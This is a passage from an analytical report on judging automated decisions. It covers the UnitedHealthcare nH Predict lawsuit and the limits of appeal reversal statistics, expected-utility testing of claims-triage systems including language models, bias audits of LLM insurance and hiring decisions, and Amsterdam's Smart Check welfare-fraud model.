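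The Senate finding does not show that the tool caused the increase, or that the additional denials were wrong.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that UnitedHealthcare's policies stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care. According to the judge, as quoted in both sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the remaining question is whether the company kept to that statement when it allegedly used AI. The answer may not settle how often the denials were wrong, because a doctor can approve a wrong denial, and a company can break its contract by letting software make a correct one.

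The company then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, according to Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) followed on 9 March. Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes what the company must produce, including:

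- all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict
- performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors
- documents about its internal AI review board
- the names of the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

The order covers the period from January 2017, more than two years before the company deployed the tool, which should allow a comparison of its practices before and after. The court refused to order disclosure of the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines built into the tool, according to *AI in Insurance Coverage Decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Outsiders will therefore have to judge the tool mostly by its effects.

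The company got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on the proposed class to 14 September. In August the two sides argued over whether the company could add a new defence so late. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists filings up to 18 September 2026 but no decision on whether the plaintiffs may represent a class or on who is right. In 2025 the plaintiffs proposed being ready for trial in September 2027.

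### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs allege in the first paragraph of their complaint that the company knows its model has a 90% error rate. They give the basis 13 pages later, where they allege "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of denials on appeal. That is a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. The reversal rate can only describe the denials that patients appealed.

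The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from a study of plans that Americans under 65 buy under the Affordable Care Act, so it probably does not describe Medicare Advantage. Even taken at face value, both figures imply little about denials in general.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them and win 180, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Then 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but nothing is known about the other 99,800. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 out of 100,000), if all of those were right, to 99.98% (99,980 out of 100,000), if all of them were wrong.

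In general, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Then:

share of denials that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between a × r and a × r + (1 − a). These bounds are 1 − a apart, so the gap depends only on the appeal rate. If patients had won only 10% of the 200 appeals instead of the much-discussed 90%, the bounds would have been 0.02% and 99.82%, almost the same as before.

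The research organisation KFF compiles better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, and Potter gives the results for 2023. Insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Using 12% and 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all denials would be overturned if every one were appealed. Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, gives a success rate of 80% for 2024, counting denials that insurers overturned only in part as successes.

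The upper bound is still nearly useless, but the lower one means that insurers refused roughly 300,000 requests in 2023 that they or an outside reviewer later agreed to cover, at least in part. These refusals probably delayed care for many people, even if some were reasonable at the time. The figures cover every insurer and every kind of treatment, so they don't show how UnitedHealthcare handles nursing care.

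Overturned appeals don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need, while an appeal concerns the insurer's decision to stop paying. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing its predictions with how long patients actually needed care.

### Who appeals and why they win

Appealed denials are not a random sample, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or someone to help them. The complaint gives examples of such help. When the insurer refused rehabilitation for Frank Perry after a bad fall, his wife, a physician, called to dispute the decision, and the insurer eventually agreed to pay. A hospital case worker appealed for Darlene Buckner after heart surgery and won the next day. A patient with the same condition but no such help might have gone home.

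The success rate of appeals is higher than the share of all denials that are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, so many of the worst denials could go unchallenged. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (2026), a study of discharge appeals at one nursing facility, notes that researchers have published little about who appeals and how their appeals end.

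Reviewers can reverse a denial that was reasonable when the insurer made it. A doctor might send a missing test result with the appeal, or the patient might get worse in the meantime. Whether such a denial counts as wrong depends on whether evaluators judge it by the evidence available at the time. Insurers may also concede an appeal because fighting it costs too much. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealthcare usually defaults or agrees to pay once a case reaches an administrative law judge, the fourth of five stages. If that is true, a reversal at that stage is weak evidence that the denial was wrong.

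A failed appeal doesn't prove that the insurer was right. Most appeals by the first five patients in the complaint failed. Carol Clemens lost hers on 29 December 2023, went home on 3 January, fell on 6 January and was in an emergency room with a brain bleed on 9 January. She might have fallen anyway. But the plaintiffs clearly don't accept that a failed appeal proves the denial was right, so they can't treat every successful appeal as proof of an error.

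Glennette Kell's case shows that two reviews of the same patient can reach opposite results. An operation had left her unable to walk, and on 27 September 2023 an independent review organisation decided that ending her nursing care was inappropriate. Her insurer had already issued a second denial, for the following period, and on 10 October the same organisation upheld it. The reviewers may have made a mistake one of those times, or they may have thought that her needs had changed in two weeks. She appealed once more and lost on 24 October, so a table of appeals would count her as one win and two losses.

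Insurers can also easily manipulate appeal rates if a regulator uses them as a target. Suppose patients win 960 of 1,200 appeals, a success rate of 80%. If the insurer approves the 600 strongest cases when patients call, before they file a formal appeal, patients win 360 of the remaining 600 appeals. The success rate falls to 60%, although the insurer's original decisions are no better. Those 600 patients get their care sooner. An insurer could instead reduce the number of successful appeals by making the forms longer, which would not help patients.

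### Checking denials at random

In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services took a better approach by checking a sample of Medicare Advantage denials against Medicare's coverage rules. According to Dinerstein, 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met the rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Among payment denials, 18% met both the coverage rules and the insurers' billing rules.

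Dinerstein compares the 13% with an 80% reversal rate and calls the 80% the algorithm's error rate, despite warning in the same article that reversals and errors are different. The two percentages have different denominators. In the following table, two imaginary insurers each deny 10,000 requests, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
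| Appeals that succeed | 960 (80%) | 960 (80%) |
| Wrong denials that nobody appeals | 340 | 5,040 |
| All wrong denials | 1,300 (13%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Share of wrongly refused patients who appeal | 74% | 16% |

Both insurers would publish the same appeal figures, though B makes more than four times as many mistakes. Insurer A combines the inspector general's 13% with the appeal rates for 2023. These figures can both be true only if about three quarters of wrongly refused patients appeal, which is hard to believe because they are old, ill and often confused by the process. A likely explanation is that many successful appeals relied on new evidence. If half of them did, only 480 of A's 1,300 wrongly refused patients would have appealed, or 37%. The two sources also cover different years, and their reviewers may have applied different standards.

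If 13% of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 were wrong, that would be 416,000 wrong denials, or only about 0.9% of the valid requests, assuming that every approval was correct. This average includes routine requests that insurers nearly always approve, so it is not much use to someone who needs a month of nursing care.

A similar check of nH Predict could start with a random sample of the company's post-acute denials. Doctors with no stake in the result would read each file and decide whether Medicare's rules required the insurer to pay. They would not see the tool's forecast, the insurer's decision or the result of any appeal, which might influence them. Including some approved cases would keep the doctors from assuming that every file was a denial, and would also show how often the insurer paid for care that the rules did not cover.

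If a review of 400 randomly sampled denials found that 13% were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 16%. That interval spans less than 7 percentage points, while the bounds in the first example were almost 100 points apart. Sampling narrows the range because unappealed denials are as likely to be selected as appealed ones. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many files, and a separate estimate for each region or ethnic group would need its own sample.

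If two doctors each spent an hour on every file at $200 an hour, reviewing 400 denials would cost $160,000, and adding 400 approvals would double that. These rates are invented, but even a bill several times larger would be small for a company that earned about $32 billion from operations in 2023. Getting access to the files is probably harder than paying for the review. If lawyers chose the 300 people in the March order at random, and experts could read their records, the experts could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about six percentage points.

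Sampling leaves two problems: files may be missing, and reviewers make mistakes. If 40 of the 400 sampled files were lost and 47 of the remaining denials were wrong, the share of wrong denials in the full sample could be anywhere from about 12% to 22%. As for reviewer mistakes, suppose 13% of denials are truly wrong, but reviewers miss a tenth of these and mark 5% of the correct denials as wrong. They would report an error rate of about 16%. Having two doctors read each file separately shows how often they disagree, but not which of them is right.

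### A forecast used as a target

STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. STAT based its report on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2023), a naviHealth spokesperson said that the tool was meant to help plan patients' discharges and that its predictions "are estimates only".

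Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might sign every denial while coordinators, under pressure to meet a target, decide which patients' cases the physician sees. The performance and pay records in the March order should help show whether this happened.

A 1% margin on a 15-day forecast would be less than four hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages across many patients. For a coordinator with 20 patients, each with a 15-day forecast, the forecasts total 300 days and the margin is three days. If one patient needs ten extra days, the other patients' stays must total at least seven days less than forecast for the coordinator to meet the target.

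This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can make a reasonable forecast harmful. Suppose three patients look alike in the database but would need 9, 15 and 21 days to recover. A forecast of 15 days is right on average, and it could help a family roughly plan for the patient's return home. But if coverage stops at 15 days, the third patient loses six days of needed care.

The target also makes the length of stays unreliable evidence of the forecast's accuracy. After the cut-off, the three stays are 9, 15 and 15 days, averaging 13. If the developer adds these stays to the database, the next three patients like them get a forecast of 13 days, and with the same cut-off their average stay is less than 12. Each forecast would seem fairly accurate because staff had made the stays fit it. No public evidence shows whether naviHealth updates its database this way. But even the original records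 reflected both how long patients needed care and how long insurers paid for it, so the tool may share the label problem of Optum's risk score.

In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare clarified that algorithms may help predict patients' needs but cannot be the only basis for a coverage decision, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. A reviewing physician who approves every forecast with little thought might appear to comply, so a regulator could learn more by checking how often reviewers depart from the forecast, in which direction, and how those patients fare. To test the forecast, the developer could compare predicted lengths of stay with the actual stays of patients whose doctors chose the discharge date without seeing the prediction.

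### What happens to patients after a denial

Medicare's coverage rules are one standard for judging a denial, but whether a denial follows them does not show whether it harmed the patient. The denied care is meant to help people recover enough to live safely, preferably at home. An evaluation based on outcomes would therefore record whether patients could walk and feed themselves a few months later, and whether they had fallen, returned to hospital or died.

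The limited evidence on outcomes is more favourable to the company than the lawsuit suggests. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study which found that nH Predict reduced post-acute care by 13% (a figure unrelated to the inspector general's), mainly because the share of stays over 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%. Deaths and readmissions did not rise. The effect was larger in for-profit nursing facilities, which have more reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and the study concluded that the tool had cut care of relatively low value. An earlier study of 300,000 patients with hip fractures, reported by the trade publication McKnight's, found that Medicare Advantage patients spent about 25 days in nursing facilities, compared with 31 under traditional Medicare, and had slightly better results, though they may have been healthier to begin with.

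These results weaken the assumption that a shorter stay is a worse one. But averages can hide harm to a minority of patients. Suppose the tool shortens the stays of 7 patients in every 100, and one of the 7 returns to hospital as a result. A usual readmission rate of 20% would then rise to 21%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for medical trials, detecting that change would take about 26,000 patients in each group. A study limited to patients whose stays the insurer cut short would need far fewer. Counting deaths and readmissions also misses patients who survive at home but can no longer get out of bed without help.

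Delay also matters. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports an analysis in which Medicare Advantage members spent 2 to 9 days longer in hospital before moving to post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare. The analysis did not test whether prior authorisation was the cause. A second study, covered by AJMC (2025), linked longer stays to a shortage of beds as well as administrative barriers, and estimated that the longer stays added 1.8 million hospital bed days in 2022. A report that counted only the nursing days an insurer saved would omit these extra hospital days.

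Buckner's denial counts in the appeal statistics as one corrected within a day, but her care was still delayed after she won her appeal on 17 November 2023. By then she had left the hospital and needed a new referral, so she did not enter the nursing facility until 21 November. The complaint says that her condition worsened in the meantime, and she was back in hospital on 29 November.

Data on families' costs would have to come from the families, since an insurer's records include only what the insurer paid. Lokken's family would have paid roughly $150,000 over the year at the rates in the complaint. Other families provide the care themselves and may lose wages, neither of which produces a bill.

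Some patients also stop requesting care. Kell had another operation in November 2023, and her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. According to the complaint, she expected more denials and went home without the care. The insurer had no request to deny, so that missed care would not appear in the appeal figures or in a random sample of denials.

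## Claims triage: judging a decision before its outcome is known

Whether an insurer was right to deny care depends partly on what it knew at the time. The same is true of claims triage, which happens much earlier. When a claim arrives, the insurer either leaves it with an ordinary handler or sends it to a specialist, such as a senior adjuster or a lawyer. A sore neck after a minor car crash usually leads to a quick settlement, but occasionally to a lawsuit that lasts for years.

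Jeff Helzner, a former philosophy professor who has spent over a decade building data systems and decision tools for insurers, argues that outcomes and labels are not enough to judge claims triage decisions. He gives four reasons in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2026), the first of three essays. Outcomes can take months or years to arrive. Labels are expensive because senior adjusters, doctors or lawyers have to read the files, and more files need reading whenever the system or the workload changes. Labels also record opinions, as do overturned appeals, and another expert might have sent the same claim elsewhere. Finally, results depend partly on luck. A claim that looked routine can get worse for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and a badly handled one can settle quietly.

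More money and patience would reduce the first three problems. Luck would remain even if the insurer had perfect records.

### Good decisions with bad results

Suppose specialist review costs £1,000, and a complex claim left in ordinary handling loses £8,000 that review would have saved. If p is the chance that a claim is complex, review pays when:

p × £8,000 > £1,000, or p > 12.5%

When a claim has a 10% chance of being complex, ordinary handling loses £800 on average, which is £200 less than the cost of review. It is therefore the right choice, even though it turns out badly one time in ten. At 30%, the average loss rises to £2,400, which is £1,400 more than the cost of review. Ordinary handling is then the wrong choice, but a manager who looked only at results would usually praise it, because it still turns out well seven times in ten.

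Looking at more claims doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the insurer has 100 claims of each kind and eventually learns which ones were complex. It counts a decision as correct if a complex claim went to review or a simple one stayed in ordinary handling.

| Policy | Correct decisions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling for all 200 claims | 160 (80%) | £320,000 |
| Review only for claims with a 30% chance | 120 (60%) | £180,000 |
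| Review for all 200 claims | 40 (20%) | £200,000 |

The most accurate policy costs the most because accuracy counts an unnecessary £1,000 review and a missed £8,000 saving as one mistake each. Maximising accuracy therefore means reviewing a claim only when the chance of complexity is above 50%. The insurer could rank the policies by what they actually cost, and over enough claims it would get the right order. Helzner's argument is therefore stronger against single results and scores that ignore the stakes than against adding up the costs of many decisions.

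### Outcome bias

People tend to judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died. They already knew the risk, so the result gave them no new information about whether operating had been wise.

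Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so their bias was probably not just a mistake.

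Outcomes can be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an evaluator often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Results can also improve probability estimates for similar decisions in future. But a claims manager who has the whole file needs this evidence less.

An insurer can reduce outcome bias fairly cheaply by giving reviewers each file as it stood on the day of the triage decision. The review should also include claims that ended well, because an insurer that investigates only the expensive failures will never examine the 30% claims that happened to settle quietly.

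### Testing choices against a stated standard

Helzner's alternative is to test how a system chooses. *Measuring AI Decision Quality* (2026), the second essay, divides a decision into four parts: the alternatives, their possible consequences, beliefs about how likely those consequences are, and preferences among them. An evaluator needs to state a standard for combining these before testing whether a system meets it. Helzner uses expected utility, which requires the decision-maker to give each consequence a value, called its utility (measured in pounds in the triage example), multiply each utility by the probability of that consequence, add up the results for each alternative, and choose the alternative with the highest total.

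Other standards can lead to different decisions. A rule that minimises the worst possible loss would send every claim to review, because review never costs more than £1,000 and ordinary handling might lose £8,000. Helzner claims only that expected utility is precise enough to test, not that it is the only reasonable standard.

The evaluator can then change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes as it should. The table starts with the claim that has a 10% chance of being complex.

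| Change to the claim | Review pays above | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | Ordinary handling |
| New evidence raises the chance to 30% | 12.5% | Review |
| Possible loss rises to £20,000 | 5% | Review |
| Possible loss rises to £8,500 | 11.8% | Ordinary handling |
| Cost of review falls to £500 | 6.25% | Review |
| Claimant's race changes | 12.5% | Ordinary handling |

None of these tests needs a label or an outcome, so an insurer can run them before the system handles a real claim.

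Expected utility alone doesn't justify the last row. Suppose doctors are slower to diagnose injuries in one ethnic group, so its members' claims more often become complex. Ethnicity would then help to predict complexity, and a system that maximised expected utility in pounds would use it. The evaluator has to add a separate rule against using ethnicity. The test in that row would still miss proxy discrimination, as does the test of changing the names on car insurance quotes.

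### How much a departure matters

No real system will meet such a standard perfectly, and Helzner's third essay, *AI Decision Evaluation* (2026), argues that a pass or fail would treat very different faults alike. One system might be inconsistent only when the options are nearly equal, while another might handle routine claims well but ignore unlikely, very expensive losses. In the triage example, leaving a claim in ordinary handling costs £40 more on average than reviewing it if the claim has a 13% chance of being complex, and £1,400 more if the chance is 30%.

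In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose a general way of scoring decisions against an ethical standard. An individual score measures how well one decision meets the standard, and a total score adds up the individual scores. A ratio score is the share of decisions that meet the standard. For example, a transparency score might be the share of a system's decisions that are transparent. An average score allows for decisions that partly meet the standard.

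The choice between these scores can change which system looks better. A triage system that makes 1,000 decisions and meets the standard in 95% of them fails 50 times, while one that makes 10,000 and meets it in 98% fails 200 times. The second has the better ratio but does more harm in total. A ratio also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. Two systems might each make ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but ten wrong choices at 13% cost £400 on average and ten at 30% cost £14,000.

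The scores also depend on what counts as one decision. Waters and colleagues note that someone could count a neural network's final output as its decision, or count the activation of every node inside it. A triage system might request documents, estimate severity and then route the claim, which could count as one decision or three. If 20 of 1,000 claims are badly routed and the other steps are sound, the failure rate is 2% with one decision per claim and about 0.7% with three. Comparing systems therefore requires counting their decisions in the same way.

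Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (July 2026) turns the proposal in the essays into a statistical measure. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises with its expected utility:

P(choose option i) = exp(α × Uᵢ) / (sum of exp(α × U) over all the options)

Here U is an option's expected utility and α is the system's sensitivity to it. If α is zero, the system chooses at random, and if α is very large, it nearly always takes the best option. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and α is 20. The system picks the better of two options 88% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, but only 60% of the time if they differ by 0.02. The measure therefore allows for inconsistency in close cases.

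Helzner tried it on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose claims to investigate from sets of two to four. The experiment varied the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random as it is raised. GPT-4o's sensitivity almost certainly fell as the temperature rose. Claude showed no clear pattern, but the test was too imprecise to detect even an effect as large as the one estimated for GPT-4o. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports a related experiment in which telling the model to maximise expected utility did not raise its sensitivity.

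The measure infers the model's probabilities and utilities mostly from the same choices it scores, and it can't estimate them well. As *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains, different losses can justify the same choice if the probabilities also differ. For example, someone who pays £1,000 for a review might see a 20% chance of losing £8,000 or a 5% chance of losing £30,000. A high α shows that the choices fit some set of probabilities and values, but these may not be sensible. A low α could come from randomness or from consistently pursuing a different aim. Helzner therefore uses α to compare conditions within one experiment, not to rank the models by rationality.

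### Language models as insurance decision-makers

Most studies of language models in insurance compare the models' answers with an answer key. *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) used exam cases for insurance clerks, simulated claims, and real claims that an expert administrator had assessed. The models were nearly perfect on simple claims and up to 94% accurate on more complex ones, often beating the human benchmarks. In another benchmark, *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), general-purpose models were weak at underwriting and settlement decisions. One model failed to combine a customer's declared high blood pressure with the product's rules on it.

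Reliability is a separate problem. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) tested 13 leading models on underwriting conversations with imperfect users and unreliable tools. Performance fell by up to 20% when a model had to succeed on every repeated attempt at a task. If the system reads an applicant's case only once, the applicant cannot know whether it would give the same answer again.

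A test that changes one fact about a case and compares the decisions needs no answer key. In an early example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no decisions, including whether to pay an insurance claim. They varied only the person's age, race and gender, which produced 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0. The model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to favour people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt suggested them through a name. Several changes to the prompt greatly reduced the differences, including telling the model that discrimination is illegal.

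Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, applied this approach to 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the damage. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged every claim with the gender field set to male, female, non-binary or not specified. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included a name and a written account of the accident. Of 432 comparisons of payouts, eligibility and severity, nine showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Seven of these involved GPT-4o, and three models showed none.

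No model treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included both a name and an account, so an ordinary audit would have passed all six. Eight of the nine differences involved claimants whose gender was non-binary or not specified. In the largest, GPT-4o awarded claimants of unspecified gender an average of $288 more than it awarded women when the prompt included a name but no account.

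The names may partly explain that result. The women were all called Mary and the claimants of unspecified gender were all called Taylor, so name and gender changed together. When the researchers removed the names, the differences that favoured unspecified gender were no longer significant. But GPT-4o then awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men, which names can't explain.

Equal treatment can also be incorrect. A model that halved every payout would pass this audit. Huang and colleagues had no objective standard for the right amount, since real claim decisions usually reflect the judgement of a single adjuster.

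These results may not carry over to newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with paired CVs. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the bias reversed in later generations. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. An insurer that handles injury claims should therefore test for disability bias as well, and repeat the tests after each update.

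Evidence on whether models respond to stakes is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties were severe. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and their choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. The tasks differ enough that an insurer can't assume either result applies to claims.

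The wording of an instruction can also affect a model's decision. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probability at which models switched decisions with the threshold in their instructions, and found that weaker models switched at different points when the same instruction was phrased differently. In triage, a model should make the same choice whether it is told that "missing a complex claim loses £8,000" or that "catching a complex claim saves £8,000".

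The instructions also have to include the stakes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has models check whether they know the losses from a false alarm and a miss before they decide. In its example, an event has a 30% chance, a false alarm causes a loss of 20 and a miss causes a loss of 80. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 from acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 from holding back, so acting is better. If either loss is unknown, the probability isn't enough to decide. If an insurer only tells a model to "refer complex claims", the model has to choose its own trade-off between false alarms and misses.

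### Consistent but wrong

A system can combine probabilities and values correctly and still be wrong about both, as Helzner acknowledges. Suppose a triage system's estimates are always a third of the true chance. It treats a 30% claim as a 10% claim and leaves it in ordinary handling, which costs £1,400 more on average than review. If the possible loss rises to £20,000, it correctly switches to review. Its choices follow from its estimates, so it would pass tests of consistency. The insurer could discover the problem only by checking what happened to the claims.

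The aims can also be wrong. The £1,000 and £8,000 are costs to the insurer. If review delays an injured person's payment by a month, and the insurer counts that delay as a £300 cost, review is worthwhile only when the chance of complexity is above 16.25%, so a claim with a 14% chance should stay in ordinary handling. More seriously, part of the £8,000 might be "saved" by pressing claimants to accept less than the insurer owes them. Neither consistency tests nor data on complexity would reveal this, so someone has to examine which costs and benefits the insurer counted.

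### Checking the probabilities with calibration

Calibration tests connect the two kinds of evaluation because they use outcomes to check the probabilities behind decisions. Earlier in this report, "calibration" described scores that mean the same thing in each group, and the same idea applies to all claims taken together. Of the claims a system gives a 10% chance of being complex, about 10% should turn out to be complex.

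Checking whether a system's probability estimates are accurate takes many cases. If a system estimates that each of ten claims has a 10% chance of being complex, and three turn out to be, that could be bad luck, since three or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Among 1,000 such claims, chance alone would usually produce between about 81 and 119 complex ones, so 300 would show that the estimates were wrong. This calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If a court ruling made hundreds of claims harder to settle at once, a well-calibrated system could have a bad year.

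Calibration alone isn't enough either. In the earlier example, 20% of the 200 claims were complex on average. A system that gave every claim a 20% chance of being complex would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send them all to review and cost £20,000 more than a system that could tell the two kinds apart. With a language model, the evaluator must also check that the model's decisions follow from the probabilities it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that stated probabilities are informative, but that a model doesn't necessarily apply the decision rule to them when it answers.

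Reviewed claims are harder to check, because the review may change the result. If a specialist settles a claim quickly, the claim may have been simple, or the specialist may have prevented a lawsuit. The insurer could ask specialists to record which claims were complex, but that would bring back labels based on opinion. It could instead leave a few randomly chosen claims above the threshold in ordinary handling. At a 15% chance of complexity, each exception would cost £200 on average, so 200 of them would cost £40,000. At 30%, each would cost £1,400, and the claimant might suffer as well. Exceptions are easiest to justify near the threshold, which is also where a small error in the probability is most likely to change the decision.

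The insurer still has to wait for outcomes. Simple claims tend to close first, so checking only the closed claims after six months would make the system's estimates look too high. A better check would follow every claim that arrived in a given month until nearly all had closed.

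## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from fairness tests to live use

Outsiders can rarely compare a model's performance in testing with its performance in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, describes the evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave in practice as limited. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an exception. The city's welfare department began designing the model in 2019 to choose which applications for social assistance to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, and tried it on real applicants in 2023, when new biases appeared in the opposite direction.

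Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the method and figures from its investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. MIT Technology Review's article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), adds interviews with the people involved.

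Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

### What the model predicted

According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In internal documents, the city set more measurable goals: investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than human caseworkers. It predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a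 year.

An investigation is unpleasant even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, in which a caseworker decides whether an application looks suspicious. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

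The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation-worthy", recorded a judgement that a file deserved a closer look, not proven fraud. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. For example, one employee might see a missing bank statement as a warning sign and another as an oversight. More than half of the training files carried the label, although by Bodaar's account most investigations find nothing wrong. The two figures may cover different periods, but the label probably included files with no wrongdoing.

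The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

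The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and planned to train staff not to trust the model too readily. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In 2022 the city had written a *Fairness Handbook*, one of many such guides that Dutch public bodies have produced, according to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which wanted the project stopped.

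### Sharing out the mistakes

The city compared groups by their false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure after considering how needless investigations affect people, and wanted to spread that burden evenly. The figures below are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
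| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. As with the insurers' models, no choice of measure could satisfy everyone. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure had more to do with the model's efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups.

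The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. For the share, the evaluator only needs to recheck the people the model flagged and count everyone in the group. The rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applicants were blameless, which means investigating some of them.

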